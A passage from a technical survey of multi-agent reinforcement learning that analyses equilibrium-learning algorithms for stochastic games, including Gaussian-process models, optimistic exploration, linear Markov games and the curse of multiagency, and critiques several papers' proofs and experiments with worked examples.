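Altabaa and colleagues test their algorithm on a small team problem. The state $x$ always stays in $[0,1]$, and both agents earn $x$ in every round. Each agent chooses $-1$ or $1$. If they choose the same number, $x$ rises by 0.1, and otherwise it falls by 0.1. With probability 0.1 in each round, the state also moves by a random amount between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. Both agents assign $x$ to the nearest of the points 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

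With five cells and two actions, each agent has 32 policies, so there are 1,024 joint policies. An agent's best reply is always to copy its partner's policy, and the 32 joint policies in which the agents agree in every cell are all optimal. If the agents start from any other joint policy and both switch to their best replies at once, they swap policies, so without inertia they never agree.

In the simulation, the first agent therefore skips each update with probability 0.25 and the second with probability 0.75. The 992 joint policies in which the agents disagree form 496 pairs that differ only in which agent uses which policy. Within each pair, the chain has the same transition probabilities as the common-reward game above. The agents come to agree when exactly one of them updates, which has probability $0.75\cdot0.75+0.25\cdot0.25=0.625$ in each phase. This takes 1.6 phases on average, and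 after five phases they agree with probability 99.3%. They settle on the second agent's original policy with probability 0.75.

A random search over the same policies would be much slower. If two dissatisfied agents each drew one of the 32 policies at random after every phase, they would agree with probability 1/32 per phase, so reaching agreement would take 32 phases on average.

The experiment used 50 trials for each of the phase lengths $10^2$, $10^3$, $10^4$ and $10^5$. Each trial started in a random state with disagreement in every cell. The experiment measured the share of trials in which the joint policy was optimal in each of the first ten phases, and the paper reports that the results corroborate its analysis. With 50 trials, a share near 0.625 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the experiment can only detect large departures from the predicted values. The problem is also easy,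 since the agents have the same interests and cells, and each has a unique best reply.

The predicted 0.625 assumes that the agents have learned the correct action in every cell by the end of the phase. How long this takes depends strongly on the exploration rate, which the paper's description of the experiment does not give. While the agents disagree in every cell, the state drifts down to 0. If each then acts at random 10% of the time, they choose the same number in 9.5% of rounds. In the long run, this puts the state in the cell around 0.75 or higher in fewer than two rounds per million, and in the top cell in fewer than one in a hundred million.

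Even a phase of 100,000 rounds would then provide almost no data about the top cell, except for a few rounds when a trial happens to start there. Both entries for that cell would keep their reset values, and an agent that updated its policy would pick its action there arbitrarily. The chance of full agreement after one phase would therefore be well below 0.625, although agreement in the lower cells would raise the state and let the agents learn about the upper cells in later phases. If the agents acted at random half of the time, the state would be in the top cell in just under 1% of rounds, which is several hundred visits in a phase of 100,000 rounds but less than one on average in a phase of 100.

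## Learning the transition law and solving the learned game

Independent learners' value estimates go out of date whenever another agent changes its policy. The transition kernel does not depend on any agent's policy, so an estimate of it stays valid while the agents learn. Model-based methods therefore estimate the kernel from play, compute an equilibrium of a finite version of the estimated game, let the agents play it, add the new transitions to the data, and repeat. But the agents must then collect data about actions they do not currently favour, and a small change in the estimated kernel can change which equilibrium the solver returns.

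### Gaussian-process regression

Suppose the next state is $f(s,a)+w$, where $w$ is normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. The learner knows the rewards and $\sigma$ but not the drift $f$. Because the states are continuous, it rarely sees the same input $z=(s,a)$ twice, so it has to generalise from nearby inputs.

Gaussian-process regression does this by starting from a probability distribution over functions, under which the values at any finite list of inputs are jointly normal. A covariance function $k(z,z')$ sets how strongly the values at two inputs are related. The RBF covariance is $\exp(-|z-z'|^2/2l^2)$ with a length scale $l$, and the Matérn family adds a parameter for how smooth the functions are. After $N$ observations $y$ of one coordinate of the next state, the distribution of $f(z)$ has mean and variance

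$$\mu_N(z)=k_N(z)^\top(K_N+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma_N^2(z)=k(z,z)-k_N(z)^\top(K_N+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_N(z),$$

where $K_N$ contains the covariances between the observed inputs and $k_N(z)$ those between $z$ and each of them. The mean is the learner's estimate, and the posterior variance measures the remaining uncertainty. The variance depends on where the learner has observed, not on what it saw there.

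With the RBF covariance and $\sigma=0.1$, the variance at every input is 1 before any data. One observation lowers it to 0.01 at the observed input and to 0.64 one length scale away, but leaves it almost unchanged three length scales away. After $N$ observations at the same input, the variance there is about $0.01/N$.

The maximum information gain $\Gamma_N$ is the most information that $N$ observations can provide about the function. It equals $\tfrac12\log\det(I+\sigma^{-2}K_N)$ at the most informative inputs. The information gain from a thousand observations is 5.8 if they are all at one input and 2,308 if the inputs are so far apart that the function values are effectively uncorrelated. On a bounded region, $\Gamma_N$ for the RBF covariance grows only like a power of $\log N$.

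*NeoRL* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2024) uses $\Gamma_N$ in a confidence band for a single agent. With high probability, $|\mu_N(z)-f(z)|\le\beta_N\sigma_N(z)$ for all inputs $z$ and all $N$ at once, where $\beta_N$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\Gamma_N}$. This requires $f$ to lie in the function space that the covariance generates, with a known bound on the norm of $f$.

### One trajectory and a central learner

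In *Equilibrium Learning in Unbounded Stochastic Games with Gaussian Transitions*, Mavroforas and Roosta build on this band to design GP-MARL, an algorithm for discounted general-sum games on $\mathbb{R}^d$ with compact action sets and no state resets. A central learner observes every transition and fits one Gaussian process per state coordinate. It predicts the next state with a normal distribution whose variance is the posterior variance plus the noise variance. From these predictions it builds a finite game on a box that grows over time, with one pseudo-state for everything outside, and solves it for an approximate Nash equilibrium. Each agent receives its own policy and acts on it independently.

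For the main theorem, fix a compact set $C$ of starting states. Let $P_\ell$ be the learned kernel and $\rho^\ell$ the joint policy after update $\ell$, and let $\rho^*$ be a policy that agrees on $C$ with the limit of the $\rho^\ell$. If player $i$'s rewards lie between $-M_i$ and $M_i$, the theorem states that

$$\sup_{s\in C}\big|V_i^{\rho^\ell}(s;P_\ell)-V_i^{\rho^*}(s;P)\big|\le\frac{2M_i}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_\ell+\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma M_i}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\eta_\ell .$$

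Here $\Delta_\ell$, which measures equilibrium selection, is the largest total variation distance, over states in $C$, between the action distributions of $\rho^\ell$ and $\rho^*$. The model error $\eta_\ell$ is the square root of the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence, over states in $C$ and all actions, between the true and learned next-state distributions, and it bounds the total variation distance between them. The proof first changes the policy, then the model, and bounds the change in value at each step.

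If $q_\ell$ is the largest posterior variance on $C$ over all actions, the confidence band gives

$$\eta_\ell^2\le d\Big(\frac{q_\ell^2}{4\sigma^4}+\frac{\beta_\ell^2\,q_\ell}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

Mavroforas and Roosta conclude that values converge on $C$ and that $\rho^*$ is an ε-equilibrium there if $\Delta_\ell$, $q_\ell$ and $\Gamma_\ell q_\ell$ all go to zero. They assume these three limits rather than derive them from the algorithm, and leave to future work the rules for choosing equilibria and collecting data that would guarantee them.

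The constants in the bound are large. In the two-agent benchmark, with $M=4$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the model term falls below 0.05 only when $\eta_\ell<10^{-4}$. Since $q_\ell$ is at least about $0.01/\ell$ after $\ell$ observations, the bound requires about 100 million observations even with $\beta_\ell=1$.

The proof also applies the finite approximation theorem to a new learned game at each update, but that theorem chooses its grid for one fixed game. Gaussian noise makes it possible to fix this gap. If the learned kernels approach the true kernel in total variation, they eventually vary within each grid cell by almost the same amount as the true kernel, so one grid works for all sufficiently late games. The rewards must also be continuous, but Mavroforas and Roosta assume only that they are bounded.

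### Paths that leave the compact set

Mavroforas and Roosta claim that the policies need to agree only on $C$, even though play continues on the whole space. They prove the two underlying bounds using the largest error over all states, and the version restricted to $C$ is false.

The policy $\rho^*$ can meet the theorem's conditions and still be far from optimal. Suppose a single player has $\gamma=0.9$, the next state is always 3 plus noise, and $C=[-1,1]$. Right earns 1 at states above 2, nothing on $C$, and between 0 and 1 at states in $(1,2]$. Left never earns anything. Let every $\rho^\ell$ play Left on $C$ and Right elsewhere, and let $\rho^*$ always play Left. If the learned model is exact, both error terms are zero. Starting in $C$, $\rho^\ell$ earns a discounted total of about 9, while $\rho^*$ earns nothing.

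The bound becomes correct if $\Delta_\ell$ and $\eta_\ell$ range over a larger set $K$ that play rarely leaves, because an error at a state matters only in rounds when play is at that state. If the true state lies outside $K$ with probability at most $p$ in every round, whatever the players do, the bound gains an extra term of $2M_i(1+\gamma)p/(1-\gamma)^2$. In the benchmark, the drift never exceeds 1 in absolute value, and the extra term is below 0.001 for two agents when $K$ is the box $[-1.5,1.5]^2$. Small errors on a compact set are therefore enough if the set also contains the states that play reaches later.

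Such a set always exists under the assumptions of the confidence band, because they bound the drift. Apart from noise, the next state lies within a fixed distance of the origin, however far away the current state is. This excludes a car's position, which changes by a limited amount per round from wherever the car is. Sukhija and colleagues mention the alternative of modelling the change in the state. The state could then move ever further from the origin, so they need a stability condition under which, for every policy, some energy function $E$ of the state satisfies $\mathbb{E}[E(s_{t+1})\mid s_t]\le\lambda E(s_t)+c$ with $\lambda<1$.

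### When the posterior variance does not shrink

GP-MARL plays the equilibrium of its current model and has no rule for exploring other actions. Suppose one player has two actions, A leading to state 1 and B to state 2, plus noise with $\sigma=0.1$. The reward is the current state, clipped to $[0,2]$. Let the covariance be 1 between inputs with the same action and 0 otherwise. If the player tries A first, the model predicts a reward of about 1 after A. For B it predicts a state with mean 0 and variance 1.01, so the expected reward is only 0.39. The player therefore chooses A forever. The selected policy never changes, so $\Delta_\ell=0$, but the posterior variance for B stays at 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the player earns about 8.6 less in discounted reward than it would by always playing B.

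Sukhija and colleagues saw this kind of failure in simulation. Planning with the posterior mean did not reach the optimal average cost on a pendulum task. Neither that method nor two others that plan with sampled dynamics solved a mountain-car task with sparse costs.

The condition $\Gamma_\ell q_\ell\to0$ has a further problem on an unbounded space, where it never holds for the RBF and Matérn covariances with variance 1. Mavroforas and Roosta define $\Gamma_\ell$ as a maximum over all inputs, however far apart, which makes it equal to $\tfrac{\ell}{2}\log(1+\sigma^{-2})$ for these covariances. Since $\ell$ observations cannot lower the variance at any input below $\sigma^2/(\ell+\sigma^2)$, the product $\Gamma_\ell q_\ell$ stays above a positive constant. The confidence width can instead use the information gain of the inputs visited during play. With a bounded drift, these inputs stay in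 a box that grows very slowly, so the gain for the RBF covariance again grows only like a power of $\log\ell$.

Finally, $q_\ell$ covers all actions, but the agents play only actions on a grid. Some variance between grid points therefore never disappears, though it is tiny when the grid is fine. Requiring accuracy only at the grid actions would avoid this problem.

### Equilibria that change with the model

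In the earlier 2×2 game, (Top, Left) gives 2 to Row and 1 to Column, and (Bottom, Right) gives 1 to Row and 2 to Column. Suppose these payoffs include estimated future values, and the solver returns the pure equilibrium with the higher estimated total. The true totals are equal, so tiny estimation errors determine which equilibrium it returns, and the choice can keep switching no matter how much data arrives. Each switch makes $\Delta_\ell$ jump and moves Row's value between 2 and 1, even though every policy the solver returns is nearly an equilibrium.

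This last property holds in general. Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan (2021) proved it for finite games in *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games*. Suppose the model's rewards are within $e$ of the true ones and its transitions are within $\tau$ in total variation (on the scale from 0 to 2). Then the earlier error estimate for cells, with $e$ and $\tau$ replacing $e_r$ and $e_P$, bounds what a player can gain in the true game by deviating from any exact equilibrium of the model. With $\gamma=0.9$, known rewards that span a range of 1, and $\tau=0.001$, the gain is at most 0.09.

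Stable selection is therefore unnecessary if the aim is a policy from which nobody gains much by deviating. The proof by Mavroforas and Roosta uses the same argument. It first shows that $\rho^\ell$ is nearly an equilibrium when the model is accurate, and uses $\Delta_\ell$ only to pass to the limit $\rho^*$. Stable selection matters for convergence of the values, and so for predicting what each player will earn. Subramanian and colleagues leave open whether the values of a model's equilibrium are close to those of some exact equilibrium of the true game. For zero-sum games, they prove that no player's value falls far below the value of the game.

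Equilibrium selection also matters if the players solve the game separately. Row might play Top from one equilibrium while Column plays Right from the other, and both would earn nothing. Subramanian and colleagues therefore assume a single planner, as GP-MARL does.

A solver could start from its previous solution each time it solves the learned game. According to Subramanian and colleagues, Doraszelski and Escobar showed that almost all finite games have finitely many equilibria, and that nearby games have equilibria close to each of these. Tracking one equilibrium on a fixed grid should therefore usually work, although a solver that compares totals still fails at an exact tie like the one above.

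### What the experiment measures

The benchmark uses the $\tanh$ dynamics described earlier, and all agents share the reward $-\min(|s|^2+|a|^2,4)$. Each agent's action affects only that agent's state, so the problem splits into identical one-agent control problems wherever the total cost stays below 4. Mavroforas and Roosta solve one of these by value iteration as a reference. In the two-agent runs, GP-MARL works on $[-0.8,0.8]^2$ with a grid width of 0.05, which gives 1,089 states, a pseudo-state and 441 joint actions.

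They report the first time at which the value error falls below a threshold:

| Setting | Threshold | Matérn | RBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, grid width 0.05 | 0.05 | 151 interactions | 312 interactions |
| Two agents, grid width 0.1 | 0.1 | 175 | 175 |
| Three agents, grid width 0.1 | 0.1 | 178 | 252 |

In the runs with grid width 0.1, the agents update their model and policies only every 123 interactions. The times 175 and 178 fall between the same two updates, so the difference between them is weak evidence about the effect of the number of agents. These counts also exclude the transitions, sampled uniformly over a box of states and actions, that Mavroforas and Roosta used beforehand to tune the covariance.

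The value error is the gap, at the current state, between the value the learned model predicts for the learned policy and the true optimal value. It does not measure how much an agent could gain by deviating, so the prediction can be correct even when the policy is not an equilibrium, as with even mixing in the zero-sum example. The benchmark also does not test equilibrium selection among players with different interests, because its agents share one reward and have separate dynamics.

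The experiment departs from the theorem by setting the planner's noise variance to zero and using only the posterior variance, while the true game keeps its noise. As data accumulate, the learned next-state distributions shrink towards points, and $\eta_\ell$ grows without limit. Near the origin the benchmark is almost linear with quadratic costs, and a calculation using this approximation shows that noise lowers the true value by about 0.22 per agent. A planner with an accurate drift and little posterior variance would therefore overestimate the value by about 0.4 for two agents. The error can be below 0.05 only while the posterior variance or some other error offsets the missing noise, and by this calculation it should rise again later.

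The benchmark also violates the assumption behind the confidence band. On an unbounded state space, every function that the RBF or Matérn covariance generates tends to zero far from the origin, but $\tanh$ does not. On a bounded box, the Matérn space contains $\tanh$, but the RBF space does not, because its functions extend to the complex plane without poles and $\tanh$ has poles there. RBF functions can still approximate $\tanh$ on the box as closely as desired.

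### Optimistic exploration

*Efficient Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Optimistic Equilibrium Computation* (Sessa, Kamgarpour and Krause, 2022) introduces H-MARL, an algorithm with built-in exploration. Each episode lasts $H$ rounds from a fixed starting state, and the rewards are known. For each joint policy $\pi$ and agent $i$, let $U_i(\pi)$ be the agent's highest value under any dynamics within the confidence band. H-MARL computes a coarse correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game in which agents choose whole policies and earn $U_i$. It draws one joint policy from this equilibrium, plays it for an episode and updates the model.

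If the band contains the true transition law, a deviation's true value is at most its optimistic value. By the equilibrium condition, this optimistic value is at most the average optimistic value of the joint policies in the equilibrium. So no agent can gain more by deviating than the average of $U_i(\pi)-V_i(\pi)$ over those policies. This gap depends on the model's uncertainty along the paths that play will follow, so either the gap is small and the agents are near an equilibrium, or the episode is informative. The model does not have to be accurate everywhere. In the example with actions A and B, the player tries B because its optimistic value is at least its true value.

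The total possible gain over $T$ episodes is at most $\bar L H^{1.5}\sqrt{T I_T}$, where $I_T$ measures how much uncertainty the agents can encounter during play. For Gaussian processes with the RBF covariance, the average gain per episode goes to zero as $T$ grows. But $\bar L$ contains the factor $n^{H/2}$ for $n$ agents. In the driving experiment below, with two agents and $H=150$, this factor is about $4\times10^{22}$, so the bound is too large to give a useful estimate of how many episodes are needed to make the average gain small.

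H-MARL can also bound its error without access to the true dynamics. It computes a pessimistic value in the same way as $U_i$, and the gap between the two is an upper bound on the gain from deviating. After $T$ episodes, Sessa and colleagues select the equilibrium with the smallest gap.

| | GP-MARL | H-MARL |
|---|---|---|
| Play | one endless trajectory, discounted | episodes of $H$ rounds with resets |
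| Equilibrium | Nash, one stationary policy per agent | coarse correlated, one shared draw of policies per episode |
| Deviations covered | all policies | a given class of policies that vary smoothly with the state |
| Exploration | none built in | optimism |
| Guarantee | near-equilibrium if model error vanishes, value convergence if selection also settles | average gain from deviating goes to zero for suitable covariances |

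Sessa and colleagues tested H-MARL in a driving simulator with two autonomous cars and one human-driven car whose behaviour the learner had to model. In a lane-merging task, the autonomous cars completed 80.9% of their missions during learning with H-MARL, compared with 72.0% when they planned with the posterior mean and 69.9% when they sampled next states from the posterior. At an intersection, the figures were 91.9%, 88.8% and 87.4%. The researchers used independent deep Q-learners as the equilibrium solver and took the last four versions of their policies as the mixture, so the result was not guaranteed to be a coarse correlated equilibrium.

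Sukhija and colleagues combine optimism with learning from a single trajectory, but for one agent. Their agent recomputes its policy only after it has gained enough new information, so the number of policy changes grows no faster than $\Gamma_T$. In a game, such a rule would also give the solver fewer chances to switch between equilibria. Their regret bound is proportional to $\Gamma_T\sqrt T$, so it is useful only if $\Gamma_T$ grows slowly. This condition again fails for the RBF covariance if the maximum that defines $\Gamma_T$ is taken over an unbounded space.

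Newer work on zero-sum games avoids the problem of selecting among equilibria, since all equilibria have the same value. In *Incentivize without Bonus* (2025), the players of a matrix game with unknown payoffs use an equilibrium of the estimated matrix in each round. The paper defines regret as the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best reply, a quantity missing from the GP-MARL experiment. *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026) studies posterior sampling for episodic games with unknown dynamics and rewards. This method keeps a probability distribution over possible games and draws from it to decide how to play.

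## Function approximation and bounds that do not count states

A table over cells needs an entry for every region of the state space, and a Gaussian process needs data near every region that play reaches. Function approximation can need far less data if observations in one state carry information about distant ones. In the simplest version, the learner is given $d$ functions of the state and the actions, called features, and represents values as weighted sums of them. It has only $d$ weights to estimate, so a bound on the number of samples can depend on $d$ instead of the number of states. The bound holds only if the game's rewards and transitions fit the features.

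### Linear Markov games

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium*, made this precise for two-player zero-sum games. Play consists of episodes of $H$ rounds. The game is a linear Markov game if a known feature vector $\phi(s,a,b)$ with $d$ entries and length at most 1 satisfies, in every round $h$,

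$$r_h(s,a,b)=\phi(s,a,b)^\top\theta_h,\qquad P_h(B\mid s,a,b)=\sum_{j=1}^d\phi_j(s,a,b)\,\mu_{h,j}(B).$$

The learner does not know the vector $\theta_h$ or the measures $\mu_{h,j}$, which may take negative values. A kernel of this form is also called low-rank, though many authors use that name only for games where the learner does not know the features either.

For any bounded function $V$ of the next state, the reward plus the expected next value equals $\phi(s,a,b)^\top\big(\theta_h+\int V\,d\mu_h\big)$. One update therefore turns any such $V$, even a discontinuous one, into a weighted sum of the features in $\phi$.

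For example, suppose the next fish stock in a lake comes from a "recovery" distribution with probability $p(x,a,b)$ and from a "collapse" distribution otherwise. Suppose also that the learner knows $p$ and the reward function $r$ but neither distribution. Then $p$, $1-p$ and $r$ (suitably scaled) serve as features, so $d=3$ even though the stock can be any real number.

Every finite game is also linear, with one feature for each combination of state and joint action, but $d$ then grows with the number of states.

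A game with linear dynamics need not be linear in this sense. If the next state is $s+a$ plus Gaussian noise, no finite $d$ is enough, because Gaussian densities with different means are linearly independent. He and Sun's theorem does not cover such games for the same reason. A deterministic rule with infinitely many possible next states also fails the condition.

### One backward step

The algorithm of Xie and colleagues is an optimistic form of value iteration for a central learner who controls both players. Before each episode it works backwards from round $H$. When it reaches round $h$, it already has an upper estimate $\overline V_{h+1}$ and a lower estimate $\underline V_{h+1}$ of the next state's value. It also has the features $\phi_\tau$, reward $r_\tau$ and next state $s'_\tau$ that it observed in round $h$ of each past episode $\tau$. It fits the weights by regularised least squares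 and adds a margin:

$$\Lambda=I+\sum_\tau\phi_\tau\phi_\tau^\top,\qquad \overline w=\Lambda^{-1}\sum_\tau\phi_\tau\big(r_\tau+\overline V_{h+1}(s'_\tau)\big),\qquad \overline Q=\phi^\top\overline w+\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}.$$

The lower estimate $\underline Q$ uses $\underline V_{h+1}$ and subtracts the margin. The algorithm then clips both to the range of possible values.

The square root is large for feature vectors unlike those in the data. In the lake example, the learner can subtract the known reward and keep only the features $p$ and $1-p$. If recovery was certain ($p=1$) in 99 past rounds and collapse was certain ($p=0$) in 3, then $\Lambda$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 4. The margin is $\beta/10$ for a joint action that leads to recovery, $\beta/2$ for one that leads to collapse, and about $0.26\,\beta$ for one with $p=1/2$. These margins apply at every stock level,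 including those the learner has never seen.

The algorithm must next turn $\overline Q$ and $\underline Q$ into values for the current state. Suppose the regression leaves these intervals for the amount that Column pays Row:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom | 0 to 1 | 0 |

Row could use the upper ends and choose Top, which guarantees 0.5 in the optimistic game. Column could use the lower ends and choose Left, which limits the payoff to 0 in the pessimistic game. The upper value of (Top, Left) is 0.5, but Row might earn 1 by playing Bottom against Left, so 0.5 is not an upper bound on the payoff of Row's best reply to Column's policy.

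Xie and colleagues instead form a one-shot game in which Row's payoff is the upper end and Column's loss is the lower end, and look for an equilibrium. Here (Bottom, Left) is one, with upper value 1 and lower value 0, so the players try the joint action they know least about. This game is not zero-sum, even though the original is, and finding a Nash equilibrium is hard in general. A coarse correlated equilibrium is enough, because no player gains by ignoring its recommendations. Row's upper value is therefore at least what any fixed action would earn against Column's part of the distribution, and induction over the rounds extends this to all of Row's policies. Each player then plays their own part of the distribution independently.

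### How the feature dimension enters the bound

The gap in each episode is the amount Row could gain by a best reply to Column's policy plus the amount Column could gain by a best reply to Row's. The regret is the sum of the gaps over $K$ episodes. The margins along the path of play bound each gap, so a bound on the sum of the margins over all episodes also bounds the regret.

Each new observation multiplies the determinant of $\Lambda$ by $1+\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$. Since feature vectors have length at most 1, this determinant cannot exceed $(1+K/d)^d$ after $K$ episodes. It follows that

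$$\sum_{k=1}^K\phi_k^\top\Lambda_k^{-1}\phi_k\le 2d\log(1+K/d).$$

The logarithm of this determinant is twice the information gain from Gaussian-process regression with a linear covariance and unit noise. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the margins for one round of the game add up to at most $\beta\sqrt{2dK\log(1+K/d)}$. The proof requires $\beta$ to be about $dH$, so summing over the $H$ rounds gives a regret of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, up to logarithmic factors.

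After $K$ episodes, the learner selects the episode with the smallest difference between the upper and lower values at the starting state. The policies from that episode form an ε-equilibrium from that state once $K$ is about $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$. For the lake with $H=10$ and rewards between −1 and 1, ε = 1 requires 270,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of stock levels.

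One factor in $\beta$ comes from reusing data. The regression targets contain $\overline V_{h+1}$, which the algorithm computed from the same episodes, so the margin must hold for every function the algorithm might have produced. The usual proof covers these functions by a finite set. Equilibrium selection complicates this step because two one-shot games with almost equal payoffs can have coarse correlated equilibria whose values differ by about 1. The algorithm therefore rounds its estimates to a finite grid of functions and uses an equilibrium of the rounded game, which is a near-equilibrium of the original one.

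Xie and colleagues prove the same regret bound for a learner who controls only Row, observes Column's actions and measures its regret against the value of the game. This version needs no rounding, because small changes to the entries of a zero-sum matrix game change its value only slightly. If the learner cannot observe the opponent's actions, regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight generally grows exponentially with the horizon. *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) obtains regret of order $\sqrt K$ in that setting, but it uses a weaker benchmark and its bound depends on the number of states. The benchmark matches the best fixed policy when the opponent's policy is fixed.

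### Finite horizons and coarse correlated equilibria

All of these bounds are for games with a last round. Backward induction then avoids the stationary fixed-point problem, as in the existence proofs, but the resulting policies depend on the round. If a discounted game with $\gamma=0.9$ is cut off after 73 rounds, as before, the factor $H^4$ is about 28 million. The guarantee against deviations also holds only for play that begins from a given state or distribution.

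In general-sum games, most results are for coarse correlated equilibria, which are easy to compute for each round and state, rather than Nash equilibria. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency*, note that even in one-shot games, a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard to compute and learning one can require exponentially many samples in the number of players.

Some researchers still aim for Nash equilibria. In 2023, Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo extended Nash-Q to linear features with a regret bound that depends on the feature dimension, according to *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026). The 2026 paper notes that estimation errors complicate equilibrium selection in this setting too.

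### Why fitted values can diverge

Q-learning and value iteration are bootstrapped methods, meaning they fit new estimates to targets built from their own old ones. Although the errors shrink when the estimates are stored in a table, they can grow without limit when features are used instead, even if the features can represent the correct answer.

In an example with one player, two states and two actions, action A leads to state 1 and action B to state 2 from either state, and all rewards are zero. The player estimates the value of A as 0 in both states and the value of B as $w$ in state 1 and $2w$ in state 2. The correct weight is $w=0$. Here $\gamma=0.9$, $w$ starts slightly above zero, and the player explores at random, so the data cover both states equally.

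After action B, the player is in state 2, where the best estimate is $2w$. The target for B is therefore $1.8w$ in both states. The least-squares fit to these targets is

$$w_{\text{new}}=\frac{1\cdot1.8w+2\cdot1.8w}{1^2+2^2}=1.08\,w .$$

The weight grows by 8% with every fit, so after 100 fits it is about 2,200 times larger. Shapley's operator contracts by a factor of 0.9, but the regression expands the values by more than the operator shrinks them. In state 2 the fitted value is $2.16w$, although no target exceeds $1.8w$. A table over cells cannot diverge in this way, because each cell stores an average of targets, which never exceeds the largest target.

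A finite horizon limits the damage but does not remove it. Without discounting, the factor in this example would be 1.2 per round, which compounds to about 9,100 over 50 rounds.

The missing condition is Bellman completeness, which requires that a one-step update of any function in the class gives another function in the class. If the class is complete, a regression with enough data reproduces the update without adding error. In the example, the updated values of B are equal in both states, and no choice of $w$ can represent equal values unless they are zero. Linear Markov games satisfy a stronger condition, since the update of any bounded function is linear. The algorithm of Xie and colleagues needs this stronger condition because its estimates are clipped and include square-root margins, so they are not linear in the features. Xie and colleagues doubt that assuming linear value functions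 would be enough, and cite a hardness result by Du and colleagues for single-agent problems whose value functions are only nearly linear.

*The Power of Exploiter* (Jin, Liu and Yu, 2021) makes weaker assumptions for zero-sum games: the learner's class contains the relevant value functions, and a second class contains their one-step updates. The algorithm keeps all value functions that fit the data almost as well as possible, instead of adding margins, and Row plays the equilibrium policy of the most optimistic one. Column plays an exploiter, an approximate best reply to Row's policy, so that the new data reveal Row's weaknesses. The idea of an exploiter comes from AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

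Their bound depends on the Bellman–Eluder dimension of the class. Take a function $f$ in the class and consider its error, which is the difference between $f$ and its one-step update. A new distribution $\nu$ over states and actions is independent of earlier ones $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$ if some error function $g$ satisfies

$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n(\mathbb E_{\mu_i}g)^2\Big)^{1/2}\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{but}\qquad|\mathbb E_\nu g|>\varepsilon .$$

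The dimension is essentially the length of the longest sequence of distributions in which each new one reveals an error that the earlier data could not. For a complete linear class, it is at most about $d$. If the states are rich observations, such as camera images, and an unknown function maps them to a few hidden states, a variant of the dimension is at most about the number of hidden states.

With rewards of at most 1 per round, the linear case needs about $d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, fewer than in the bound of Xie and colleagues by a factor of $d$. But Jin, Liu and Yu know of no efficient way to search the set of plausible value functions, and this problem is open even for a single agent. The algorithm of Xie and colleagues, by contrast, runs in polynomial time.

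### Exponential growth in the number of agents

With $m$ players, one could use features of the state and the full joint action. For a finite game with $S$ states, the feature dimension $d$ is $S\prod_iA_i$, where $A_i$ is the number of player $i$'s actions. This is the size of a joint-action learner's table, and its exponential growth with $m$ is known as the curse of multiagency.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues gave each player its own features $\phi_i(s,a_i)$ of the state and that player's action. Cui, Zhang and Du independently did the same in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space*. When the other players' policies are fixed, each player faces a linear single-agent problem. For a finite game, the feature dimension is only $S\max_iA_i$.

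As with other independent learners, a player's value estimates become outdated whenever the others change their policies. Cui and colleagues handle this with policy replay, which stores old policies instead of old data. To update round $h$, the players replay the stored policies up to that round and then follow their current ones, which produces fresh data with fixed regression targets. In every state, each player then adjusts its action probabilities with a no-regret rule for many iterations. The average over the iterations is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium of that round's game, and the players use a shared random number to choose which iteration to copy. Apart from the shared random numbers and a few bits of communication per update, each player needs only the state, its own actions and its own rewards.

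Cui and colleagues' algorithm collects a batch of data in every iteration of the no-regret rule and needs about $m^4H^{10}d^4/\varepsilon^4$ samples. Wang and colleagues' algorithm uses single samples but explores with uniformly random actions, and needs about $m^2H^6d^4A^5/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $A$ is the largest number of actions of any player. Ignoring constants, with $m = 2$ players, $H = 10$ rounds and $\varepsilon = 1$, the second bound is smaller if $A$ is at most 8.

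### For which policies the features must work

A player's expected rewards and transitions depend on the others' policies, so a linearity assumption must specify which of those policies it covers. Requiring linearity in the player's features for all of them is too strong. Suppose two policies of Column differ only in state $s_1$. Row's expected rewards under them also differ only in $s_1$, and this difference must be a weighted sum of Row's $d$ features. Repeating this for $n$ states in which Column's action affects Row gives $n$ functions, no two of which are nonzero in the same state. They are linearly independent, so $n\le d$. The players can therefore affect each other in at most $d$ states. Wang and colleagues call such a game "essentially tabular".

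Wang and colleagues require linearity only for linear argmax policies, in which each player picks the action with the largest weighted sum of its features, but this is still demanding on a continuum. If Column's features let it play Left below a threshold $t$ and Right above it, for any $t$, then Row's expected reward for matching Column jumps at $t$. Step functions with different thresholds are linearly independent, so no finite set of features is enough for Row. The condition can hold if Column's features take only finitely many values, for example one set per cell. Cui and colleagues require approximate linearity for the policies that their algorithm evaluates, which are not known before it runs. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) describes Cui and colleagues' condition as covering every Markov policy, which is stricter than their own definition.

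Their definition allows for an error $\nu$ in the fit, which gives a learning guarantee for quantised games. Suppose all players use the same $N$ cells, and consider the largest difference in rewards or next-state distributions (in total variation) between two states in each cell. If these differences add up to at most $\nu$ over an episode under any policy, the algorithm finds an equilibrium with error $\varepsilon+4H\nu$ from about $m^4H^{10}N^4A^4/\varepsilon^4$ samples. The corollary of Cui and colleagues is stated for a Nash equilibrium, but the theorem it relies on gives a coarse correlated equilibrium.

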